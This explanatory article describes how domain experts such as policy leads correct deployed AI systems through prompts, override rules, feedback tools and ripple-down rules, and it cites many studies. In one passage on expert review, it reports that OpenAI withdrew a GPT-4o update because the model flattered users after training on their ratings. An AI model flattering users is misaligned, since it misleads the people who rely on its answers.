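# How domain experts can keep correcting an AI model after it is deployed

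## What can be changed in a deployed model, and by whom

An AI model is deployed once people rely on its output for real work, such as drafting clinical notes, reviewing contracts or deciding which products may appear on a website. Its users then bring it cases that its builders did not foresee, and the rules it should follow keep changing. The people who know what the right output would have been are often domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers or policy staff, who know the subject but do not build or train models. Whether they can change what a deployed model does depends on where the behavior comes from, which may be the model itself or another part of the system.

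### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose an online marketplace uses software to check every new listing before buyers can see it, and the software blocks all knives. The marketplace's policy lead, who decides what sellers may offer and has never trained a model, rules that sellers may now list kitchen knives but still not combat knives. The software should now allow a chef's knife while continuing to block a double-edged dagger.

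The checker uses a base model, a general-purpose model that the marketplace rents from another company. Training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and whatever the model has learned about knives is stored in them. The marketplace cannot freely change the weights, though some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. The rest of the checker is outside the weights. Each time the checker runs, the base model receives a prompt containing the listing's text and standing instructions. These instructions may include a policy text, a written statement of the marketplace's rules. A case library, a store of decided examples, may add earlier decisions on similar listings to the prompt. Override rules, which are if-then rules outside the model, can replace its output when their conditions hold.

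Lawyers as well as engineers need to distinguish a model from the system around it, because laws such as the EU AI Act put different duties on those who supply models and those who supply finished systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, the model includes its weights and any adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights that engineers attach to a base model. Standing instructions, databases of reference documents and run-time settings belong to the rest of the system. A filter on inputs or outputs may belong to either, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in *Recital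 97*, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

Any of these parts could be blocking the chef's knife. The policy lead might correct the policy text and see no effect, because an old override rule still rejects every listing with "knife" in the title.

Changes to the outer parts of a deployed model can noticeably affect the quality of its answers, as a case from spring 2026 shows. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had complained for weeks that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes, none of which involved retraining. On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once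 been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added a line to the standing instructions, one that a policy lead could have written, capping the text between the model's actions at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line. When engineers later removed prompt lines to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. A marketplace that rents its model would have a harder time finding such a problem than Anthropic, which builds the model and can inspect every layer.

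Renting a model also limits who may decide what. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers direct their applications and users direct the model's work within those boundaries. The marketplace would be a developer. If the provider's boundaries ruled out some kind of listing, the policy lead should not be able to get around them with better wording.

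### Three reasons for a change

Sometimes the model misapplies a rule. If the checker rejects an empty wooden knife block, it is wrong even under the old rule, because a knife block is not a knife.

In other cases the model was right until the world changed. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Donald Trump as president of the United States and has to be updated to name Joe Biden. That correction went out of date when Trump returned to office in 2025. The same would happen to the checker if sellers started to offer combat knives under a new trade name.

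The policy lead's decision changes the organization's rules, so it belongs to neither kind. The checker made no mistake when it blocked chef's knives last month. After a plain error, engineers can test the repaired system against the answers that experts agreed on earlier, which are still a good guide, but a change of rules makes some of those answers wrong. A team that tests the new checker against last month's decisions will count every correctly approved chef's knife as a failure, and a case library full of blocked kitchen knives will bias the checker toward the old policy.

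Model providers also change their written rules, but changing the text does not by itself change a model's behavior. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's guidance around five values. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised text and that it was exploring new training methods. If even OpenAI, which controls the weights of its models, has to wait for their behavior to match a written rule, the policy lead should not assume that announcing the knife decision has put it into effect.

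### The revision cycle

A revision takes six steps: noticing a wrong output, specifying what it should have been, changing part of the system, testing the result, releasing it to users, and recording what changed and why. The policy lead can do the first two alone, by reading complaints from cookware sellers and writing down which knives count as kitchen knives. Changing, testing and releasing have usually needed an engineer.

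*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the older pattern through a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. The practitioners computed a grouping, and the biochemists criticized it at a meeting, saying for example that two proteins should not be together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then carefully adjusted the parameters and recomputed the groups for the next meeting. They found this process so slow that they built algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

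Language models have removed part of this work, since anyone can write instructions in plain English, but much of the division of labor remains. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Eighteen teaching experts contributed more than 130 sample dialogues. These were too few for fine-tuning, so the developers expanded the set to 1,000 synthetic dialogues, which they did not have time to check directly before training. In three workshops, pairs of experts also revised the criteria for a good answer, which a second language model then used to score the chatbot. The experts could see where the automatic scores differed from their own judgment, but they could not reword a criterion and watch the scores change, so their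 edits stayed small.

Faults in a deployed model can be hard to notice. Anthropic could not at first tell complaints about Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the faults. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. Similarly, a cookware seller's rejected listing would help the policy lead much more than a message that "the checker is broken."

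Even with an engineer available, a team may not know what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 of 19 practitioners who build products on language models had trouble turning test results into improvements. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot came across as patronizing. The fix could have been to adjust the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the course of the conversation, and the team couldn't tell which from the complaint. Most of these practitioners rented their models, as the marketplace does.

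A repair that requires new weights may also have to wait for a scheduled training run. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a technology company that maintains its own coding model, with 92 billion parameters, and does full runs of further training on scheduled cycles. Each run needs a lot of computing power, and examples meant to improve different abilities have to share limited space in the same training data.

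Experts can more easily take over changes to the prompt. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace in which experts and developers write prompts together, keep every earlier version, and rate outputs without knowing which prompt or model produced them. Online counseling experts reported that they could write prompts and run evaluations without outside guidance. This evidence is thin because it comes from the builders' own interviews with six experts and three developers, and the experts' reports don't show that the counseling software improved. But it does suggest that changing and testing prompts requires an engineer mainly when there are no tools that non-engineers can use.

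Such tools let more people change a live system, which makes the last two steps more important. After problems of its own, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

### From an expert's remark to a model update

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, mapped the step in the middle of the cycle, where a practitioner turns an expert's remark into a technical change. They distinguish feedback on the domain ("kitchen knives are tools, not weapons") from feedback on single cases ("this listing should have gone through"). On the technical side they start from the usual formula for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers:

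θ̂ = argmin over θ in Θ of Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over all examples (x, y) in D

Training, that is, looks for the parameters θ that make the total error on the dataset D as small as possible. The loss function L, which scores how wrong each output is, expresses the training objective, and Θ is the range of parameters open to the search. A practitioner can alter D, L or Θ. Suppose a public official says that a project's chance of funding should rise with the size of the population. The practitioner can add or remove examples until the data bear this out, add a penalty to L for models that violate it, or search only among models that obey it. Two kinds of feedback and three kinds of update make six combinations:

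| | Change to the data | Change to the training objective | Change to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on the domain** | Rebalance the examples, generate new ones, or turn an expert's rule into labels | Add a penalty for breaking a stated requirement, such as fairness between groups | Choose among candidate models, or edit the weights of a simple one directly |
| **Feedback on single cases** | Have experts label, relabel or reweight examples | Attach a cost to particular errors, or infer a requirement from judgments on pairs of cases | Add or remove the features the model uses |

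Experts do not phrase their feedback in these categories, so the practitioner has to work out what change it calls for. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer objects that the data include too few people from a minority group, the practitioner can collect more cases or give the existing ones more weight. If the lawyer says that some factor usually matters little, the practitioner has to choose between new data and a new penalty. If the lawyer has only a general sense of what the model should not do, the practitioner must ask further questions before changing anything.

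Chen and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that researchers had mostly studied feedback from technical people, such as engineers and data scientists, and had neglected doctors, lawyers and officials. Many methods could in principle use a lawyer's knowledge, but researchers had seldom asked lawyers for it. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because lawyers and regulators have little time to label data, and few of them can express a requirement mathematically. They gathered their references by following citations and do not claim the survey is exhaustive, so the finding is their judgment of the literature rather than a count.

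The taxonomy also omits the policy lead's easiest options: rewriting a policy text, adding an override rule or storing a decided case in a library. It covers only supervised learning, and every update in it produces a new set of trained parameters, whereas these options leave D, L and Θ unchanged. This omission matters more now than it did in 2022.

### Three demands on a correction

In a correction, an expert states that an output was wrong and what it should have been. Whichever part of the system the correction changes, it has to fix the case in question, extend to similar cases, and leave everything else alone. For example, if the expert says a listing for a chef's knife should not have been blocked, the system must then allow that listing and also one for a paring knife described in quite different words. It must still block daggers and allow garden chairs.

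Research on model editing, which alters a model's weights to change particular answers, defines these demands exactly. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), an edit is reliable if the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. It generalizes if the model also answers equivalent questions correctly. It is local if the model's outputs on unrelated inputs hardly change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. In the example of the president, the edited model should answer "Joe Biden" however the user phrases the question, and should still name Emmanuel Macron as president of France. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) credits the same line of work with the original three metrics, and *LOKI* (2026) still treats them as standard.

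These definitions fit the knife case badly in two ways. First, they depend on which inputs count as "equivalent". Anyone can recognize a rephrased question about the president, but whether a gardener's machete is more like a chef's knife or a combat knife is a policy question that only the policy lead can answer. Second, locality measures whether the model's outputs stayed the same, not whether they are correct. If the checker mistakenly allowed a certain dagger before the edit and still does, the edit scores as perfectly local.

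Researchers can measure, without changing a model's weights, how far corrections extend to new cases. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), researchers gave a system the correct answers to 299 questions about clinical trials. The system used them to write 24 small programs for working out values and stored 72 approved queries. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score for such values, which combines the share of correct values it found with the share of its values that were correct, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To rule out memorization, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

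That is good evidence for the second demand, but the corrections came from an answer key, so no clinician had to notice or explain an error. An average can also rise by seven points while the system gets some cases wrong that it previously got right. Testers therefore also look at the negative flip rate, the share of test cases with such regressions.

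## How an expert's objection becomes a usable correction

Before engineers can test a correction for regressions, someone has to find the wrong output, record what is wrong with it, and decide which other cases the correction covers. The marketplace's policy lead knows that sellers may list chef's knives, but can't use that knowledge to correct the model until they see the blocked listing, which is one of thousands.

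### Which outputs an expert sees

No expert can read everything a deployed model produces. Some outputs reach the policy lead because a user flagged them or a seller appealed a blocked listing. The software can also flag cases automatically, for example when the model's confidence is low, or the team can sample outputs at random.

Flags and appeals take the team little work, because users find the errors. But users report only the errors they notice and mind. Suppose that in one week the checker wrongly blocks 100 kitchen knives and wrongly allows 100 combat knives. Sellers appeal 60 of the wrong blocks. Sellers of the combat knives have no reason to complain, and buyers report only 5 of those listings, because most people who would object never see them. A policy lead who reads only appeals and reports will see 60 cases where the checker was too strict and 5 where it was too lenient, and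 will probably loosen the rules. That would let more combat knives through, even though the two kinds of error are equally common.

A random sample of 500 listings would contain about five errors of each kind, so an expert would spend most of their time on the 490 or so listings that the checker handled correctly. Ten errors are also too few for a precise estimate. By chance, the sample could easily contain from 4 to 16 errors, which would put the error rate between 0.8% and 3.2%. If the team instead drew half of the sample from the blocked listings, where errors are more common, the 500 listings would contain about 28 errors. The raw error rate of 5.6% would then be almost three times the true rate of 2%, so the team would have to weight each half by its share of all listings before quoting a figure.

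*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. Experts labeled 150 of its answers. The researchers had sampled these by category, so they do not apply the accuracy they measured to the other 2,024 answers. They also found that a support ticket's status is a poor guide to whether the user got help. Of the tickets marked complete, 18% still had an unsolved problem, while 319 tickets with a solved problem were not marked complete.

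Automatic flags miss errors too. At Argonne, fixed rules assign a cause to each failed answer, and a language model checks the assignment. The two disagreed on 354 of 2,169 answers, and experts can concentrate on those. But if the rules and the model make the same mistake, the answer isn't flagged for an expert. The model's stated confidence was little help, because it was often highest where the two agreed. User ratings can mislead in a different way, because people may reward an answer for pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, and attributed the flattery partly to training on their ratings.

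Some errors are not visible in the output an expert reads. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, a reviewer can check a drug's classification against its name in the same row, but nothing in the answer shows that a trial is missing. Two comparison systems in which the language model itself picked the trials missed about one in ten relevant records, while the paper's system, which used a database query to pick them, found 99.3%. To catch omissions, an expert has to search the source independently, at least for a few questions.

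### What the expert records

When an expert at Argonne opens an answer for review, they see the evidence behind the automatic diagnosis. They can accept the diagnosis, replace it and explain why, or mark the case as unsuitable for evaluation. If they do nothing, the case stays "uncertain", so silence isn't recorded as approval.

The explanation matters because similar wrong answers can have different causes, and if an expert records only "wrong answer", the team has to guess which one applies. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers a question about how to reach the internet from a computing job. The diagnostic software first tests whether the passages the assistant retrieved from the documentation were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, it tests whether the answer is anywhere in the documentation. If the answer is there, the search failed, and the people who maintain the search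 have to fix it. If it isn't, somebody has to write the missing page. If the passages were sufficient and no tool failed, the fault probably lies with the model or its instructions.

Three domain scientists labeled the 150 answers, and a fourth settled their disagreements. Reviewers then used the written explanations to propose twelve changes to the diagnostic rules and instructions. Nine failed the tests, mostly because they tried to change a verdict without changing the evidence available for it. The other three passed, and agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers. On the 52 answers that the designers had not used, agreement rose from 35 to 40, though both the gain and the sample are small. This work improved the diagnosis of failures, but no expert-approved change to the documentation had yet reached the live assistant.

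### Labels, rules and prompts compared

The policy lead could express the knife decision by marking listings as right or wrong, writing a keyword rule, or describing in plain English what to block. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared these three methods in a study of 37 people who could not program, most of them undergraduates at two US universities. Participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had drawn many comments. Each first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers measured each participant's results against that person's own labels.

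Each participant then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. The labeling tool trained a small model on the participant's labels and kept showing the comments that the model classified with the lowest confidence. The rule tool removed comments that matched lists of keywords, and suggested synonyms. The prompting tool passed the participant's written instructions to GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues measured precision, the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the tool caught. F1 combines the two. The table shows the differences after 15 minutes, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

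| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts minus labels** | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| **Prompts minus rules** | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |
| **Rules minus labels** | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompting was also fast. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. After that they made little progress, and precision leveled off or fell. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments and seldom made an existing instruction more specific, which they found more tiring.

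Participants who refined their prompts often could not convey a fine distinction. One failed to teach GPT-4 the difference between a threat and a comment that just contains "shoot" or "kill". Another could not work out why an instruction about harmful descriptions had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". A third pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the tool still did not remove it. Keyword rules were easier to understand because the tool showed which phrase had triggered a removal, but participants often could not fix them because the same words are harmless in another context. Participants who used labels could not tell which label had caused a mistake. Some participants mixed the methods, for example by listing exact words in a prompt to stop GPT-4 from generalizing.

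Participants had no clear favorite among the tools. They found labeling easiest when they had only a feeling for what they disliked, rules easiest for a specific topic or event, and prompts easiest for a general preference they could put into words. A policy lead with a clear decision is closest to the last case. But the participants were students filtering comments to their own taste, with a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and newer models probably handle nuances better. The study is stronger evidence about people than about models, because many participants found it hard to say exactly where a boundary lies, and a better model does not remove that difficulty.

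### Drafting rules as a group

Several experts working together may think of cases that one would miss. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) partnered with OpenAI to observe 19 online workshops over 15 weeks in early 2024, in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for how a model should respond to questions about mental health. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they could not see what a rule would do, and one warned that a sensible-looking rule might have unforeseen consequences. They also spent much of their time on exact wording. Sample conversations helped, because an expert who kept seeing the same bad reply could write a rule to prevent it.

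Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad, a shared document with a sidebar in which each expert can privately test a model that follows the current draft. An expert can also rewrite a bad reply, and the software then proposes a general policy statement that should lead the model to give the better reply. The group can accept or change the proposed statement.

Ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts tried the PolicyPad software in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes drafting another part with a simpler editor that also let them test a model. Of the statements written with PolicyPad, 51.9% (40 statements) contained something new compared with existing policies such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. With the simpler editor, 18.2% (10 statements) did. One legal group wrote, for example,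 that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

New statements are not necessarily good ones. When experts rated the policies of another group in their field, their ratings of how important the considerations were and how much they agreed with them did not differ significantly between the two tools. The research team's own members made the final judgments of novelty after GPT-4.1 had screened the statements.

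The experts may also have agreed too easily. They accepted every statement the software suggested, although one admitted that the suggestions "weren't necessarily dead on". They rarely challenged one another, possibly out of politeness toward new colleagues. A policy that nobody opposed in a 25-minute session may still contain rules that some of the experts would reject on reflection.

### How far a correction reaches

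"Allow this chef's knife" could apply to one listing, to all kitchen knives, or to kitchen knives until the end of a holiday sale. Software that turns remarks into rules has to determine which meaning is intended. In *Agent Gym* (2026), a language model reads an expert's plain-language remark and proposes conditions narrow enough to match only the intended cases, yet general enough to cover similar ones later. If the rule fails to match, program code requires the model to broaden it. A rule that is too broad is harder to detect because it still handles the original case correctly.

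*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for coding agents, which are models that edit software and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Suppose a programmer tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." A language model first decides whether the message contains a possible correction, and reads the earlier conversation to work out what the words refer to. It then extracts the required behavior, the scope (here, a single project), and any conditions or exceptions, and must support the result with the programmer's own words. An instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no lasting rule, and neither does a remark whose scope remains unclear.

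Next, the system prepares a runtime check, which tests the agent's work during later tasks. A simple requirement, such as a word limit, becomes ordinary program code. The rule about workarounds calls for judgment, so a language model compares the old file with the new one and decides whether the reason is still there, even if reworded. The check becomes active only after it has correctly judged three to nine invented cases, a mix of ones that comply with the rule, violate it or fall outside it. If no check passes this test, a clear rule remains as written guidance for the agent. If the agent's work fails an active check, the check can block an action or send the work back for revision, up to three times per request in the main experiments.

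Zhou and colleagues tested the decision about scope on 192 instructions. The system stored 113 of the 120 lasting instructions, none of the 48 that applied to a single task, and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. Two independent judges agreed in only 105 of the 120 lasting cases that the resulting rule preserved the behavior, the scope and the triggering condition, so about one lasting correction in eight was lost or distorted.

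A rule applied to the wrong questions can do more damage than a lost rule. In the study of clinical trial questions, corrections raised the system's average F1 by seven points and the share of fully correct answer tables from 52.6% to 68.5%. Most of the gain came from a minority of the 31 kinds of question. F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1% for dosing schedules, but changed by less than one point for 20 other kinds. For the 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, a group of cancer drugs, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a similar kind of question. The system had tested each rule against corrected values only for the kind of question it came from, so the tests could not reveal that a rule would fail on other kinds. The researchers concluded that experts must approve every learned rule.

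The researchers simulated all these corrections from an answer key, so they were consistent. Real reviewers overlook errors and contradict one another. The gains therefore don't show how much time clinicians would spend making corrections or how well the system would work if some were bad.

### Conflicts with earlier corrections

Suppose the policy lead allows kitchen knives in May, and a colleague blocks a cleaver in June. The second decision could be an exception to the first, a reversal of it or a mistake. If the system simply stores both, its behavior will depend on which one it happens to look up.

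TellOnce compares each new correction with the rules already in its library, then reuses, revises or replaces an existing rule or adds a new one. A request to "be detailed this time" does not change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. The system removes an old requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. In a test on 16 corrections from three users' records, it chose the right kind of update for 15 and also identified the right existing rule for 13. Most errors involved closely related rules. Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable error rate. The task was also easier than the one a marketplace faces, because a programmer can overrule their own earlier remark, while the policy lead and the colleague may each believe they have final authority.

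More corrections also make it harder to find the right ones. When the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of applicable rules that the system selected for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and the share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. A team that never merges or retires old rules will gradually lose some of their benefit.

Test results can settle some conflicts. The software in *RuleChef* (2026) turns corrections into "patch rules" and keeps a patch only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall or precision improves. This works well for plain errors. But after a policy change, held-out examples with outdated answers could make the software reject a patch that implements the new policy. An older technique, ripple-down rules, avoids many conflicts by attaching each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.

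### Criteria that change as experts see outputs

All these methods work best when the expert already knows the right standard and only has to state it. But people who judge model outputs often discover their standard as they judge. The policy lead, for example, may have no view on replica swords for stage fighting until a theater supplier lists one. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), Shankar and colleagues described this as "criteria drift" in 2024. They reported that users need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changes the criteria, and that some criteria depend on the outputs people have seen.

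*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes several tools for requiring users to specify their criteria at the start. But criteria drawn from a handful of example listings may not fit others, and the finished rules have to cover every listing, including those to which two criteria apply at once.

Reviewers' standards can also drift without anyone noticing. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated as controls. If a participant rated the same control idea one point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted a point from that participant's other second-wave ratings. Without such a correction, a team could mistake more generous reviewers for a better model. The marketplace could measure drift the same way by putting a few old listings, unmarked, back into the review queue every month.

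A team needs the reason for each correction as well as the verdict, because an expert's judgment can change without improving. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators of chatbot answers who gave positive scores with negative comments, or gave scores without reasons. In one case they appeared to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. Over two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. If the policy lead only clicks "allow", nobody can tell later whether the lead refined the standard or was careless. A written reason, such as "replica swords with blunt edges are theater props", also lets the team find the earlier decisions that this new criterion overturns.

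Experts may also disagree with each other for good reasons. In the PolicyPad sessions, mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should act like a therapist, and legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest next steps to users. Some lawyers also doubted that their profession's ethical rules should apply to an AI model. A fourth reviewer, like the one at Argonne, can reasonably turn a split vote into a single label when one of the experts has misread the case. But when experts disagree about the model's role, a single label would hide a policy choice that someone with the authority to make it should make openly.

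### Feedback that models fail to follow

Even a clear and correct objection may not change what the model does. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this under favorable conditions. A model tried to solve a problem, and if it failed, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake. The first model then tried again, up to ten times in all. The researchers used nine sets of tasks, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and several models from early 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4.

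Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. The researchers compared it with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it took up all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15 to 25% below the ceiling in competition mathematics and 3 to 8% below it on the science questions. The researchers also examined why Claude 3.7 left problems unsolved in four of the task sets. Between 62.8% and 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task set and model version, occurred despite clear and accurate feedback. Another language model classified the errors, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample.

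Detailed feedback worked much better than telling a model only that its answer was wrong. With full explanations, one version of Llama 4 solved 73.3% of the competition problems, 26.7 percentage points more than with the minimal feedback. Discarding answers that the model had already tried also helped, but not enough to reach the ceiling. The researchers could not explain the remaining gap, which was unrelated to the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how well known the subject was. Different models also kept failing on different questions.

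These results do not transfer directly to the marketplace. The feedback concealed the final answer, so the model had to work it out from hints, whereas the policy lead would say that the chef's knife is allowed. The models are also well over a year old. But in newer work, Zhou and colleagues found a related problem when people state exactly what they want. They took 29 preferences from one programmer's past corrections and tested six models on new tasks. Without a reminder, the models complied in 31.6% of cases. Compliance rose to only 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and to 54.0% with only the relevant ones. When the system also checked the work against each rule, compliance reached 70.1%.

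Models that grade other models' outputs can be similarly insensitive to their instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for health conversations and left the conversations unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the cases involving Gemma and 32.2% in those involving Llama. A team that uses a model to apply its experts' criteria should therefore occasionally change a criterion to check whether the grades change too.

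In the main evaluation of TellOnce, simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. Zhou and colleagues counted how often an agent's work violated at least one of the user's preferences. On ClawArena, one of two benchmarks, which uses workplace-style tasks, agents without memory of the corrections violated a preference almost every time. Agents with TellOnce did so 34.7% to 68.8% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 73.6% to 88.1% for the best rival memory system. On travel-planning tasks, the rate with TellOnce was 12.6% to 14.5%. The quality of the work hardly changed.

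The checks account for much of the improvement on ClawArena. The violation rate there was about 15 to 16 percentage points higher when the same rules were supplied only as text. The evidence from simulated users is weaker. In a comparison with five real researchers, the simulation was good at predicting when a person would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only about two-thirds of the time.

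## Rules that override the model's output

TellOnce's checks worked better than reminders in the prompt because they ran outside the model. Override rules also run outside the model, so they take effect even if it would have ignored an instruction. But once the marketplace has hundreds of these rules, each new one can interfere with the others.

### Why large rule bases became hard to maintain

Engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from large collections of if-then rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes one of the first medical expert systems in routine use, Garvan ES1, which added comments to patients' biochemistry reports to help their family doctors. Its staff had to keep revising it from 1984 until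 at least 1989.

Rules are hard to revise because they interact. Suppose the marketplace keeps a flat list in which one rule blocks every listing with "knife" in the title and another allows everything in the cookware category. A dagger listed as cookware with "knife" in its title matches both rules, so someone has to decide which takes precedence. A list of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs that could conflict, and the person who edits a rule often did not write the others. Narrowing a rule to fix one listing may also undo the decision a colleague wrote it to enforce.

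Longer interviews with the experts would not have made the rules complete. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, argues that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even when its subject stays the same, and cites a system that always needed one more important change. Paul Compton, the computer scientist who had reported on that system, concluded with colleagues that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the case in front of them. For example, the policy lead may struggle to define a kitchen knife but can easily say how this chef's knife differs from that dagger.

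### Attaching each correction to the rule that erred

With ripple-down rules, the method that grew out of Garvan ES1, experts supply only such differences. The rules form a tree that starts from a default answer. If a rule's conditions hold, the software then tests the exceptions attached to that rule. If the conditions don't hold, it tests the next alternative. The last rule whose conditions held gives the answer.

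When the answer is wrong, the expert states the right answer and picks the conditions for a new rule. The software leaves the existing rules unchanged and attaches the new one at the end of the path that the case took, so the new rule can affect only later cases that take the same path. The software also stores the case that prompted the rule, known as its cornerstone case. If the rule later makes a mistake, the expert sees the cornerstone case next to the new case and has to choose at least one condition that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case.

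Suppose the marketplace allows listings by default and has one rule, which blocks any listing with "knife" in the title. The policy lead wrote it because of a double-edged combat knife in the hunting category. The rule also blocks a chef's knife with a single-edged, 20 cm blade, listed as cookware. The lead marks the listing as allowed, and the software displays the combat knife for comparison. The lead picks the category as the relevant difference, which creates Rule 2 in the table below.

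A month later, a seller lists a "dagger-style knife" with a double-edged, 25 cm blade as cookware. Rule 2 allows it, and the lead objects. The software displays the chef's knife, the case stored with Rule 2. It would reject the condition "blade longer than 15 cm" because the chef's knife also meets it and would be blocked again. Only the dagger meets the condition "double-edged", so the lead uses that for Rule 3.

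| Rule | When the software tests it | Condition | Answer | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | Allow | None |
| 1 | After Rule 0 | Title contains "knife" | Block | Combat knife, double-edged, in hunting |
| 2 | If Rule 1 holds | Category is cookware | Allow | Chef's knife, single-edged, 20 cm, in cookware |
| 3 | If Rule 2 holds | Blade is double-edged | Block | Dagger-style knife, double-edged, 25 cm, in cookware |

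Rule 3 applies only to cookware with "knife" in the title, so the software never tests it on a pack of double-edged razor blades, and the pack stays on sale. In a flat list, a rule against double-edged blades would have removed the razor blades too.

The check protects only the stored cases. Preston, Compton and colleagues write in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that this validation "is not total". Some grapefruit knives have two serrated edges, and Rule 3 now blocks them. The software gave no warning because no stored case resembled a grapefruit knife. The lead will have to notice the mistake and add another exception.

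A policy change can make stored answers out of date, as it can with other test cases. If the stored case behind Rule 1 were a chef's knife from when the marketplace banned all knives, the lead would find no relevant difference between it and the new case. Preston and colleagues' program lets the expert give the stored case the new answer too. But an expert who does this only to save time removes the protection for the earlier decision.

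### Several conclusions about one case

The marketplace may need more than one decision about a listing, for example to allow a cleaver but require proof of the buyer's age. A later version of the method, multiple classification ripple-down rules, follows every branch whose conditions hold and reports all the conclusions it reaches.

A new rule at the top of the tree could affect any stored case, which makes it harder to check. The software looks for a stored case that the rule would wrongly cover, shows it to the expert, and asks for another condition. It repeats this until no such case remains. There may be thousands of stored cases, but Preston and colleagues report that the expert usually needs to see only two or three to make the rule precise enough.

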